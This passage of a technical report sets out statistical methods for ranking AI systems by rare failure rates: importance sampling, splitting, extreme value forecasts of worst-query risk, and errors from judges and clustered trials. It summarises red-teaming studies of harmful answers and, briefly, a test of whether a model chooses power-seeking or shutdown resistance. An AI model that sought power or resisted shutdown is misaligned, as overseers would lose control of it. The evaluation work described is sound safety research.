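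A proposal distribution can miss some failures without changing the ranking. If one system fails r times as often as another whose proposal misses nothing, the order reverses only when the first system's proposal misses more than 1 − 1/r of its failures. That threshold is a third when r is 1.5, half when r is 2 and 80% when r is 5. This matters because testers can seldom find every way a system fails. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) notes that in high-dimensional problems, finding all the dominating points, roughly the most likely failure in each separate region, can take too much computation to attempt.

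If all the proposals miss the same share of failures, every estimate is too low by the same factor and the ranking doesn't change. An equal share is more plausible for variants of one model than for unrelated models. Even then, a variant may fail in a way that the others can't, as configuration C can by misusing its tools.

### Protecting the comparison

One safeguard is to draw some whole outputs from the original system. If a tenth of them come from the original distribution P and the rest from the proposal Q, the weight of every output becomes

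P(x) / ( 0.1 · P(x) + 0.9 · Q(x) )

With this whole-output mixing, no weight can exceed 10, however long the output is, so the variance can never be more than ten times that of plain sampling, even if the proposal misses most failures. Mixing token by token, as Angell and colleagues do, limits only the ratio for each token.

However, mixing is unlikely to find the missing failures in a small test. Only 200 of the 2,000 outputs for System 1 would come from the original system, and there is a 3% chance that those 200 would include a destructive command. If one did appear, the estimate would jump to about 5,000 per million, 25 times the true rate. The tester would at least learn from such a jump that the proposal has a gap.

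Using several proposals works better, as long as one of them covers the missing route. Suppose half of System 1's outputs come from the old proposal and half from a second one that issues destructive commands half the time. The tester weights each output using its probability under the combination of both proposals, not just the one that produced it. The estimate for System 1 is then about 200 per million, with a standard error of 5.5, and the ranking is right again with the same total of 2,000 outputs.

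The tester should build the proposals in different ways, since two steering strengths along the same direction may well share a gap. Angell and colleagues mention several alternatives to their steering method, including prompting, fine-tuning and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features. Each additional proposal increases the computation needed to calculate the weights.

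Testers can also use failures found in one system to check the other systems' proposals. For each failure, however it was found, they calculate P(x)/Q(x) with each other system's model and proposal. If the ratio is far larger than that system's usual weights, its proposal rarely produces a failure that the first system can produce. Testers should then widen the proposal and draw a new sample. The original failure must stay out of the new estimate because it didn't come from the proposal.

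In the example, a single destructive command from a red-team exercise would expose System 1's gap. Exchange can't reveal a failure that nobody has found in any system. Some failures also don't transfer. A harmful tool call by C, for instance, has no counterpart in a configuration without tools.

The remaining safeguard is to run plain sampling on every system as well. By the rule of three, 20,000 plain outputs have about a 95% chance of including at least one of System 1's destructive commands. That sample is ten times the size of the weighted test but much smaller than a full comparison by plain sampling would need.

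The number of plain failures is weaker evidence than their weights. System 1 would fail about four times in 20,000 plain outputs, while its weighted estimate predicts one failure. If the weighted estimate were right, four or more failures would still occur about 2% of the time, and two or three would not be surprising. But a single destructive command with an enormous weight would be enough to show that the estimate is wrong.

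The plain arm becomes less useful as failures become rarer. If a proposal misses failures that occur once in a million outputs, detecting them takes 3 million plain outputs. With a limited budget, the company should use most of its plain outputs on the configurations that look safest, because a proposal that misses failures makes a system look safer than it is.

### Splitting across systems and levels

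Splitting copies the runs that get closest to a failure and needs no separate proposal distribution. *A Preliminary Study of Optimal Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (Shortle and Chen, 2008) combines it with OCBA to choose the best of several designs. Shortle and Chen observe that ordinary splitting improves each design's estimate regardless of how the designs compare, while OCBA treats each run as a single unit. They therefore choose the number of runs Nᵢⱼ for each design i at each level j to maximise the probability of correct selection for a given total amount of computation.

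They solve the smallest case, with two designs and two levels. Let γᵢ be the failure rate of design i and pᵢⱼ the chance that a run at level j reaches the next level. The variance of each design's estimate is approximately

γᵢ² · [ 1/(pᵢ₁Nᵢ₁) + 1/(pᵢ₂Nᵢ₂) ]

If all runs cost the same, the sum of the two variances is smallest when

Nᵢⱼ ∝ γᵢ / √pᵢⱼ

The harder level within a design gets more runs. Of the two designs, the one that fails more often gets more runs, because its estimated failure rate has the larger absolute variance and the comparison depends on the absolute difference between the two rates. Shortle and Chen call this allocation between designs possibly counter-intuitive.

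They then compare the variance with that of plain simulation and an equal split, assuming that both levels are equally hard to pass. The figures in the last two columns are for systems 1 and 2, which have rates of 0.0002 and 0.0001.

| Method | Variance relative to plain simulation | Systems 1 and 2 | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, no splitting | 1 | 1 | 162,000 |
| OCBA alone | Between 1/2 and 1 | 0.97 | 158,000 |
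| Splitting alone | 4√γ for each design | 0.051 | 8,300 |
| Both | At best 2√γ₁, where γ₁ is the higher rate | 0.048 | 7,800 |

Nearly all the improvement here comes from splitting. Better allocation alone can at most halve the variance, and only if one design fails far more often than the other, in which case the two are easy to compare anyway. Once splitting is in place, better allocation reduces the number of runs needed by another 6%.

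These gains come from formulas rather than experiments, and they assume an ideal intermediate level. For System 1, the tester would need a warning sign that appears in about 1 in 71 runs and precedes every failure, and about 1 in 71 of the runs that show it would have to fail. Shortle and Chen left the general problem open. They expected combining the two methods to bring larger gains when there are more than two designs, where the problem no longer separates into one part for designs and one for levels.

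Crain developed two algorithms for comparing a larger set of designs. The first, Single Optimization, appears from its name to choose all the run counts together. The second, OCBA+OSTRE, combines OCBA with the Optimal Splitting Technique for Rare-Event Simulation, an existing method for dividing runs among levels. Crain proves that both reach the same maximum probability of correct selection in theory. In numerical tests, both could outperform plain simulation, OCBA alone and splitting alone, and OCBA+OSTRE seemed to work better in practice. The advantage shrinks when failures are not rare.

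For language models, Liu and colleagues supply the quantity that such a combination needs. They prove that with many parallel answers, their splitting estimate is approximately normal, and they derive its variance. After the first stage of writing, each group of unfinished answers at a checkpoint contributes

(π² / α) · (U + V)

where π is the probability that an ordinary answer falls into the group and α is the group's share of the continuations. U measures how much the chance of an eventual failure still changes before the next checkpoint, and V how much this chance differs among answers in the same group. The best α for each group is therefore proportional to π√(U + V), much as the allocation between two systems follows their standard deviations. Liu and colleagues' experiments use the simpler rule of equal shares.

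To compare systems, the tester can put the standard deviation of each system's splitting estimate into OCBA, preferably measured by repeating that system's whole run several times.

Splitting can also miss failures. If destructive commands follow beginnings that look harmless, it will generate few continuations from those beginnings. But because the M groups get equal shares, no answer can weigh more than about M times as much as in plain sampling. Splitting therefore produces every kind of failure at least about 1/M as often as plain sampling does. A badly tuned proposal has no such minimum unless the tester mixes the original system into it.

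*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive splitting to a model's internal activations instead of its text. Splitting methods are hard to apply directly to text because it consists of discrete tokens and doesn't change gradually.

### How far tuning can be automated

Ahn and Kim decided against importance sampling because tuning it depends heavily on the problem and is often impractical, though they said it might be worth exploring in some cases. Shortle and Chen had similarly objected that it usually requires specific knowledge of the system and is sensitive to the model's assumptions. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) adds that good proposal distributions are hardest to construct when the random input has many dimensions, but reports substantial progress with methods that refine the proposal in stages.

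The objection is stronger when a tester compares systems, because comparing ten systems takes ten good proposal distributions rather than one. The worst one can determine how much sampling the comparison needs and even how the systems rank.

Angell and colleagues partly addressed this with an automated search that chose a proposal for each of five language models. The savings they report suggest that tuning proposals is practical for harmful text from models whose weights are available.

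The tester still has to supply a steering direction that makes the particular failure more likely. A direction that weakens refusals, for example, may not make an agent more likely to delete files by mistake. The tester also has to use one setting for all queries, and Liu and colleagues' comparison suggests that it can work badly for some of them.

More automation wouldn't remove the danger of missing a failure, either. The cross-entropy search scores each setting by the failures in the pilot, so a kind of failure absent from the pilot can't affect which setting it chooses. Angell and colleagues also measured how accurately the method estimates query risks, which differs from how often it ranks two systems correctly.

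Ahn and Kim's alternative also depends on the problem, because the tester has to know which family of distributions the losses follow.

For the company, automated tuning suits A, B and D better than C. Steering against refusals should expose much of the harmful text that any of the four can write, but C can also fail through a chain of tool calls that involves no refusal. C would then probably have the poorest proposal, so a low weighted estimate for C is weak evidence of low risk until plain sampling of whole sessions supports it.

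## Extrapolating to failures not yet seen

Importance sampling needs a proposal that produces the failure. If the tester can't build one, or if failures are still too rare with one, the remaining option is to study less extreme outputs and extrapolate. The tester fits a curve to the observed part of the distribution and uses it to estimate the failure rate further out. This can rank systems that haven't failed at all, but only if the distribution keeps following the curve beyond the data.

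### Two tails that cross

Two new hypothetical systems have normally distributed severity scores. System A has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and System B has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Their failure rates depend on the severity at which an output counts as a failure.

| Threshold | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | Worse system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.9% | 9.1% | A |
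| 5 | 2.3% | 2.3% | Equal |
| 6 | 0.13% | 0.38% | B |
| 8 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 32,000 | B |

At a threshold of 8, B fails about 110 times as often as A. A tester who counted outputs above 4, because they are easy to find, would pick the wrong system. Counting outputs above 8 would give the right answer, but the tester would need about 32,000 outputs of B to expect one failure.

The standard deviations are much easier to compare. With 100 outputs from each system, the chance that A's sample standard deviation exceeds B's is less than 1 in 10,000. If the tester knows the scores are normally distributed, those 200 outputs are enough to show that B has the worse far tail.

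### Ranking by a tail parameter

Ahn and Kim, who proved that counting breaks down as the threshold rises, turn this idea into a selection procedure. They assume that the tester knows which family of distributions the scores follow but not the parameters. In many families, one quantity determines how fast the tail thins out. Ahn and Kim call this quantity the tail parameter and rank the systems by it instead of by their failure rates.

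Their main case is the gamma distribution, which has a shape κ and a scale θ. As the threshold ν rises, the failure rate p satisfies

ln p(ν) / ν → −1/θ

The shape drops out, so the system with the smallest θ is eventually the safest. If the tester divides T trials in fixed proportions α, the chance that the estimated scales of the safest system b and a rival i come out in the wrong order shrinks roughly as e^(−ρT), where

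ρ = α_b · I_b(x) + αᵢ · Iᵢ(x), with I(x) = κ · ( x/θ − ln(x/θ) − 1 )

and x is the value at which the two estimates are most likely to tie:

x = (α_b κ_b + αᵢ κᵢ) / (α_b κ_b / θ_b + αᵢ κᵢ / θᵢ)

The threshold ν doesn't appear in these formulas, so the ranking gets no harder as failures get rarer. For two systems with exponentially distributed scores (a gamma distribution with κ = 1), means of 2 and 3, and an equal split of trials, the decay rates are:

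| Threshold | Failure rates | ρ, counting failures | ρ, tail parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5% and 14% | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 790 | 0.0004 | 0.020 |
| 30 | 1 in 3.3 million and 1 in 22,000 | 0.00002 | 0.020 |

At a threshold of 30, counting failures takes about a thousand times as many trials as comparing the scales.

Many other families reduce to the gamma case after a change of variable. The tail parameter is the variance for normal scores, the variance of the logarithm for lognormal scores, and one divided by the exponent for Pareto scores, which have a power-law tail. The parameter listed for the Weibull distribution works only if all the systems have the same shape, because otherwise the shape determines which tail is heavier.

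Like OCBA, the procedure allocates trials in batches, but it divides each batch using the split that maximizes the smallest ρ under maximum-likelihood estimates of the parameters.

Ahn and Kim tested it on ten systems in each of six families, with budgets of up to 20,000 trials. It made fewer errors than the alternatives in every family. An equal split of trials that also ranked systems by the tail parameter came second or tied with counting failures, even though counting used its own best allocation. At the lower of the two thresholds, the systems failed in 1.5% to 6% of trials, so the advantage should be larger for catastrophes, which are rarer. Counting may do better at thresholds low enough for failures to be common, and Ahn and Kim left open where the change occurs.

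Their method assumes that the safest system is the same at every threshold beyond some point. The tail parameter doesn't show where that point is. Suppose B's standard deviation were 1.1 instead of 1.5. B would still have the larger variance, but the two failure rates would cross at 13 instead of 5. At a threshold of 8, A would fail about twelve times as often as B, and the tail parameter would name the wrong system. For normal scores, the crossing lies at

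(μ_A · σ_B − μ_B · σ_A) / (σ_B − σ_A)

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The tester should calculate this point from the fitted values and use the tail parameter only if the failure threshold is well beyond it. If it isn't, the tester can compare the failure rates that the full fitted distributions give at the threshold.

### What a wrong family does

Ahn and Kim ran no experiments in which the assumed distribution family was wrong, and left unknown distributions to later work. Suppose system A from the original example keeps its mean of 3 and standard deviation of 1, but its scores follow a Laplace distribution, which has longer tails than a normal one. A's failure rate at a threshold of 8 is then about 1 in 2,400, or 13 times B's. A tester who assumed normal scores would still name B as the riskier system because B has the larger standard deviation, and drawing more outputs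 would only make the tester more confident in that wrong answer.

A goodness-of-fit test on several hundred scores would probably show that A's distribution isn't normal, but it would be much less likely to reveal a separate kind of failure. Suppose instead that A's scores are normal, except that 1 output in 1,000 goes wrong in a different way and scores around 10. A's failure rate at 8 is then about 1 in 1,000, roughly 30 times B's, while its standard deviation rises only from 1 to 1.02. A test of 100 outputs has a 90% chance of including no such failure, and the other outputs provide no evidence of it.

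A serious worry for language models is that severe failures may have their own causes rather than being extreme versions of milder mistakes. If a command that deletes a database has its own cause, a curve fitted to mild mistakes will not predict how often it happens.

### Fitting only the tail

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in large samples, needs a weaker assumption. Its best-known theorem is analogous to the central limit theorem, but for maxima instead of averages. If the distribution of the highest of n independent draws, suitably rescaled, converges as n grows, the limit belongs to one of three types: Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull.

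A related theorem describes everything above a high threshold u. For nearly all common continuous distributions, the amount y by which a score exceeds u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is the scale parameter and ξ is the shape parameter. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and follows a power law. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, the scores have a finite maximum. The tester only has to choose a u high enough for the approximation to hold, and no longer has to know the family of the whole distribution. Multiplying the formula by the share of outputs that score above u gives the failure rate at u + y.

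Suppose a tester grades 1,000 outputs on a scale with no maximum. Fifty of them score above 20, and the fitted σ is 8. The estimated share of outputs above 80 depends heavily on ξ:

| ξ | Estimated failure rate above 80 |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 in 21 million |
| 0 | 1 in 36,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 5,400 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 2,000 |

With 50 scores above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14 when ξ is near zero, which is too large to distinguish neighbouring rows reliably. In a real fit, a higher estimate of ξ usually comes with a lower estimate of σ, which narrows the range of failure rates somewhat. Even so, changing ξ by one standard error changes the estimated failure rate by very roughly a factor of 20.

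Lowering u would include more scores and reduce this error, but the formula fits worse further from the tail. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021) identifies two biases that a low threshold causes. The true tail differs from the generalised Pareto distribution, and the estimates of ξ and σ are off because they come from scores that don't quite follow that distribution. The paper derives corrections for both biases for heavy tails with ξ below 1, which let the tester use a lower threshold.

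The fit also gives the quantile q and CVaR at a level α beyond u. If a share s of the outputs score above u, then

q = u + (σ/ξ) · [ ( s / (1 − α) )^ξ − 1 ]

CVaR = q + ( σ + ξ(q − u) ) / (1 − ξ)

In the example, with ξ = 0.2, the 99.9% quantile is about 67 and the 99.9% CVaR is about 89. The sample CVaR at that level would be just the highest of the 1,000 scores, while the fitted CVaR uses 50 of them. The denominator 1 − ξ is a weak point because the estimate grows without bound as ξ approaches 1. When ξ is 1 or more, the true CVaR is infinite.

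Troop, Godin and Yu (2019) used these formulas in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* to look for the system with the lowest 99.9% CVaR among five. They tried 50 thresholds, tested whether the scores above each one fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, and discarded any threshold that gave a ξ above 0.9. Three experiments used scores from generalised Pareto, lognormal and Weibull distributions respectively. The first 1,000 of 5,000 trials used randomly chosen systems, and most of the rest used whichever system looked least risky. In every experiment, the ordinary sample CVaR picked the right system more often at first, but the fitted CVaR did better later. A tester with only a few hundred outputs per system may therefore do worse by extrapolating.

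Heavy tails also allow a simpler extrapolation, because they look alike at different scales. Deo and Murthy (2020), in *Optimizing Tail Risks Using an Importance Sampling Based Extrapolation for Heavy-Tailed Objectives*, use this to reach a rare tail share β from a more common share β₀. In its simplest form, the rule is

CVaR at β ≈ (β₀/β)^ξ × CVaR at β₀

Suppose two systems have 95% CVaRs of 10 and 14, with ξ equal to 0.5 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Going from the worst 5% to the worst 0.1% multiplies the first CVaR by 7.1 and the second by 3.2. The 99.9% CVaRs are then about 71 and 45, so the first system, which looked safer at the 95% level, is worse at the 99.9% level. This scaling doesn't hold for light tails, such as those of the normal distribution.

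These methods don't suit a typical severity scale very well. On a scale from 0 to 100, a fit with a positive ξ predicts some scores above 100, which are impossible, and a scale with five steps has no smooth tail to fit. For language models, query risk is better to extrapolate because it varies continuously even if the judge gives only yes-or-no labels.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

A developer tests a few hundred or a few thousand queries before release, but users may send billions. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, apply extreme value theory to query risks, aiming to forecast the highest one among n future queries from a test of m queries, where m is much smaller than n.

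They first convert each query risk p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p but spreads out the tiny probabilities that would otherwise crowd together near zero. The method then has three steps:

1. Sort the m scores. The highest stands for the top 1/m of queries, the second-highest for the top 2/m, and so on.
2. Take the ten highest and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
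3. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, read off the score, and convert it back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest risk by the same factor. Suppose we test System 1 on 1,000 queries, and the tenth-highest risk is 1 in a million and the highest is 1 in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm rises from −6 to −4, so the factor is two-thirds. Two more tenfold increases would bring it to −2.67 and then −1.78. System 2 also has a highest risk of 1 in 10,000, but its tenth-highest is 1 in 100,000, so its factor is four-fifths.

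| Number of queries | Highest risk, System 1 | Highest risk, System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 360 |

For simplicity, each line in the table is based on two points instead of ten. The ranking of the systems reverses, as it did for A and B, but here it depends on how many queries the system will receive. A developer who compared only the highest risks in the test would rate the systems as equal.

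The straight line assumes that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail. Jones and colleagues support this assumption by analogy with training language models, where the logarithm of prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation. Searching more queries for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. This analogy is a reason to try the line, but it doesn't prove that the assumption holds. If the scores had a heavier tail, the line's forecasts would eventually be too low.

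### How accurate the forecasts are

The main experiments used requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries for each. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that the tested model would answer with one particular harmful sentence. A single pass through the model gives this probability, so they could measure tiny risks without sampling answers. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the risk for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared the line fitted to the ten highest scores with a log-normal fit to all the scores.

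| | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log error, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Mean log error, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Mean log error, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 means the forecast is off by a factor of about 50, and 2.4 means a factor of about 250. The log-normal fit does worse because it depends mostly on ordinary queries, which provide little information about the riskiest ones. Its errors are also more dangerous because underestimating the risk gives false reassurance.

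When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the settings for worst-query risk, 72% were. If the mean error of 1.7 powers of ten covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Most forecasts are fairly close, but some are far off, and the tester can't tell in advance which ones. Testing with 1,000 queries instead of 100 reduced the mean error by about 0.7 powers of ten.

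Comparing systems by the probability of one fixed sentence can mislead, because a model may be just as willing to give the harmful information but word it differently, and so look safer than it is. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked them for a keyword. The mean log error fell to 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest risk in the test would stay the highest. The test left out substances for which a first sample of queries already included one with a risk of 50% or more. It also couldn't detect risks much below 1 in 500, so the forecasts were less likely to be wrong by many powers of ten.

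In one test without attackers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, under 100,000 different system prompts. The straight-line fit had about half the log error of the log-normal fit on individual questions, but the two had similar errors on averages over ten questions. A model's answers in a quiz may also differ from what it does as an agent with real tools.

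All these experiments draw the test queries and the later queries from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt to the model. Their largest forecasts cover about a thousand times as many queries as the test, which is still far fewer than in a deployment with billions of queries.

### Choosing between two red-teaming models

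Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to choose which model should write queries for a red-teamer who wants to find the query with the highest risk. The choice is between Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet costs 10 to 100 times as much per query in their scenarios, so the same budget buys, for example, 50,000 queries from Haiku or 5,000 from Sonnet. The red-teamer tests between 100 and 1,000 queries from each model, forecasts the highest risk each would reach with the number of queries the budget allows, and spends the budget on the model with the higher forecast.

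Across 223 settings, the forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two highest risks differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

This is the most direct evidence on how well such forecasts rank two options. Even with a hundredfold difference, about one choice in five was wrong. Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts tend to be too high here, and more so the further they extrapolate. Haiku's forecast always has to extrapolate further than Sonnet's because Haiku's queries are cheaper, so this bias favours Haiku. Comparing two systems with the same number of test queries and future queries may be somewhat easier, because their forecasts would share more of the bias.

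### Forecasting without a fitted tail

Angell and colleagues forecast the worst query without assuming any shape for the tail. Let F(τ) be the share of queries whose risk is at most τ. If n new queries come independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one has a risk above τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

The tester replaces F with the shares observed in the test. If 1% of the tested queries have a risk above 10%, the chance that 100 new queries include at least one such query is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

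Angell and colleagues tested the formula on 7,725 queries, 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. They estimated each query's risk by importance sampling, used a random 30% of the queries as the test set, and predicted the worst risks among the other 70%. The predictions were close to the observed values at several levels of τ.

The random split makes this easier than forecasting for new requests, because each query in the larger group has, on average, about seven rewordings of the same request in the test set. Splitting by request, so that all 25 rewordings fall on the same side, would be a harder and more realistic test.

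The formula also can't forecast risks higher than that of the riskiest query in the test. For any τ above that risk, the observed F(τ) is 1, so the forecast is zero however many new queries there are. The formula works well if the test already includes queries about as bad as the ones the developer fears. Otherwise the tester has to extrapolate by extending a line, as Jones and colleagues do.

Angell and colleagues point out that their estimates could replace the fixed sentences in the line method, so that the forecast covers any answer the judge considers harmful. A model would then gain no advantage in a comparison from merely wording its harmful answers differently. However, the combined method would keep the main weakness of importance sampling. If one system's proposal misses a kind of failure, that system's highest scores may be too low, and extending the line can make the underestimate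 larger.

### When a factor of ten matters

If two forecasts are each within a factor of ten of the truth, they rank the two systems correctly whenever the true risks differ by more than a factor of 100. In the worst case, the forecast for the riskier system is ten times too low and the forecast for the safer system is ten times too high. For the same reason, forecasts that differ by more than a factor of 100 also give the correct order.

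Forecasts don't always stay within a factor of ten, and their errors are seldom at opposite extremes. Suppose the errors of the two forecasts are independent and follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale. The chance of a wrong order is then:

| Ratio of true risks | If 86% of forecasts are within a factor of ten | If 72% are |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 41% |
| 10 | 15% | 22% |
| 100 | 2% | 6% |

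When two systems' risks differ by a factor of two, the forecasts rank them only slightly better than a coin toss would. The table is probably too optimistic about hundredfold differences, because the red-teaming forecasts were wrong 21% of the time when the risks differed by at least that much. That error rate is consistent with a minority of forecasts being off by several powers of ten. Systems 1 and 2 have forecasts of 1 in 60 and 1 in 360 for 100,000 queries, a ratio of six, which is too weak a basis for ranking them.

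Errors shared by two systems' forecasts don't affect how the systems rank. If both forecasts are ten times too high, their ratio is still right. The tester should therefore give every system the same queries, so that an unusually dangerous query tends to raise all the forecasts instead of just one. Jones and colleagues' results also support this, since their forecasts were sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test.

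The tester can also check the method on the systems being compared before relying on it. With 10,000 test queries, they can fit the lines to a random 1,000, forecast each system's highest risk among the other 9,000, and see whether the forecasts rank the systems correctly. Repeating this with different random subsets shows how often the ranking changes. If it changes often over a ninefold extrapolation, the tester has no reason to trust it over a thousandfold one. A stable ranking is weaker evidence, because the check covers only failures that the 10,000 queries can already produce.

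## Errors that can reverse the ranking

A proposal that misses one kind of failure can put two systems in the wrong order, and so can a curve from the wrong family. Four other errors can do the same even if the tester draws plain outputs and counts the failures, and running more trials of the same kind won't fix any of them. These errors come from the judge, trials that are not independent of each other, the choice of prompts, and systems that recognise a test.

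### Judge error

A judge can miss a failure or flag a harmless output. Its sensitivity is the share of failures that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. For a system with failure rate p,

flagged rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Suppose one system fails in 100 of every million outputs and another in 10. The judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable outputs.

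| Per million outputs | Riskier system | Safer system |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 10 |
| Failures that the judge flags | 90 | 9 |
| Harmless outputs that the judge flags | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All flagged outputs | 1,090 | 1,009 |

The difference between the two systems has shrunk from tenfold to 8%. The tester now needs about 870,000 trials of each system, instead of 37,000, for the expected difference to reach the one-sided 5% threshold.

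The order reverses if the judge raises slightly more false alarms on the safer system. With a false-alarm rate of 0.11% instead of 0.1%, that system has 1,109 flagged outputs per million and looks riskier. A gap of 81 false alarms per million is enough to reverse this comparison.

Real judges can have much higher false-alarm rates. *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a way to make audio-language models refuse harmful requests, compared its judge with human labels on 500 outputs. The judge flagged 43 of the 314 safe outputs, or 14%, and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. In all 43 false alarms, the model had clearly refused and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of the danger. A system that explains its refusals could therefore look more dangerous than one that refuses in a single sentence.

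Judges also disagree with each other. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), one judge flagged 4.4% of a set of outputs and another flagged 0.3% of the same set.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, drawn from four open-weight models. By the paper's counts, they agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper's printed percentages for harmful and harmless answers are swapped.) Angell and colleagues used the same judge for their repeated-sampling results. Their requests were plain, though, while many of the answers people checked came from attacks that can distort a model's writing.

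The audit then tested four judges on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On answers to plain requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. These figures are low partly because ordinary refusals, which are easy to judge, rarely entered the set, as StrongREJECT had not flagged them. The difference in accuracy is still a problem for anyone comparing the two models. Using several judges is not a reliable remedy, because they were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong.

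In one of the same audit's comparisons, the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest rate once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that two judges reversed the ranking of two language models. Gemma 3 12B answered biology questions correctly 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges placed it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma had written them. These are accuracy scores rather than rates of rare failures, but the formula for the flagged rate is the same.

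### Correcting the judge or reviewing its flags

The standard correction solves the formula for the failure rate:

p = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with both error rates estimated from outputs that people have labelled. The correction works badly for rare failures because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In the example, the estimate for the riskier system depends on the difference between about 1,090 flagged outputs per million and about 1,000 false alarms per million. Measuring the false-alarm rate with a standard error of 30 per million would take more than a million labelled harmless outputs.

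With a smaller sample, the correction may give an estimate of zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a judge that compared pairs of review comments. The judge had raised 3 false alarms in 94 labelled pairs, or 3.2%, so the researchers set the estimate to zero whenever the flagged rate fell below that. A company that estimated catastrophe rates this way could get zero for every configuration. The correction also fails if the judge flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

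Sharing one correction between systems can also reverse their ranking. Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates on one model and applied them to both, which put Gemma 33 and 22 points behind when it was actually 12.7 and 11.5 points ahead. Another method used separate human labels for each model and got the order right, but put Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points. When the judge is poor, that method relies mostly on the human labels, so it wouldn't help much with catastrophes, because a few hundred labelled outputs would probably include none.

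It is better to have people review every flagged output. A million outputs from each system give about 2,100 flags in all, and review reduces these to 90 for one system and 9 for the other, which restores the tenfold difference. The tester doesn't need to know the false-alarm rate, but the reviewers have to be right. If they confirm only a small share of the flags, a ranking by raw flags would have been mostly noise.

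Reviewing flagged outputs doesn't find the failures that the judge missed. Suppose the riskier system produced 100 failures and the safer one produced 10 in the same number of outputs. If the judge caught 5% of the riskier system's failures and 90% of the safer system's, reviewers would count 5 and 9, and the riskier system would look safer. This happens whenever the judge's sensitivity is higher for the safer system by a larger factor than the failure rate is higher for the riskier one. Checking unflagged outputs at random is unlikely to find the missed failures. If there are ten per million unflagged outputs, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

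The tester should instead measure the judge's sensitivity on a sample with many failures. If half the outputs from an importance-sampling proposal are failures, a sample of 200 contains about 100. For each system, people label all 200 outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. About 100 failures are easily enough to tell a sensitivity of 90% from one of 5%, at least for the kinds of failure that the proposal produces.

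### Clustered trials

Outputs that answer the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of answers to different prompts. If a test has N outputs in total and m for each prompt, they are worth

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. Here ρ is the correlation between two outputs for the same prompt. It is 0 if every prompt has the same query risk, and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. With ρ = 0.1, 100 prompts sampled 100 times each are worth 10,000 / 10.9, or about 917 independent trials.

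| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 917 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5,263 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

All three tests use the same number of outputs. Further sampling of the first 100 prompts could never make them more informative than 1,000 independent trials.

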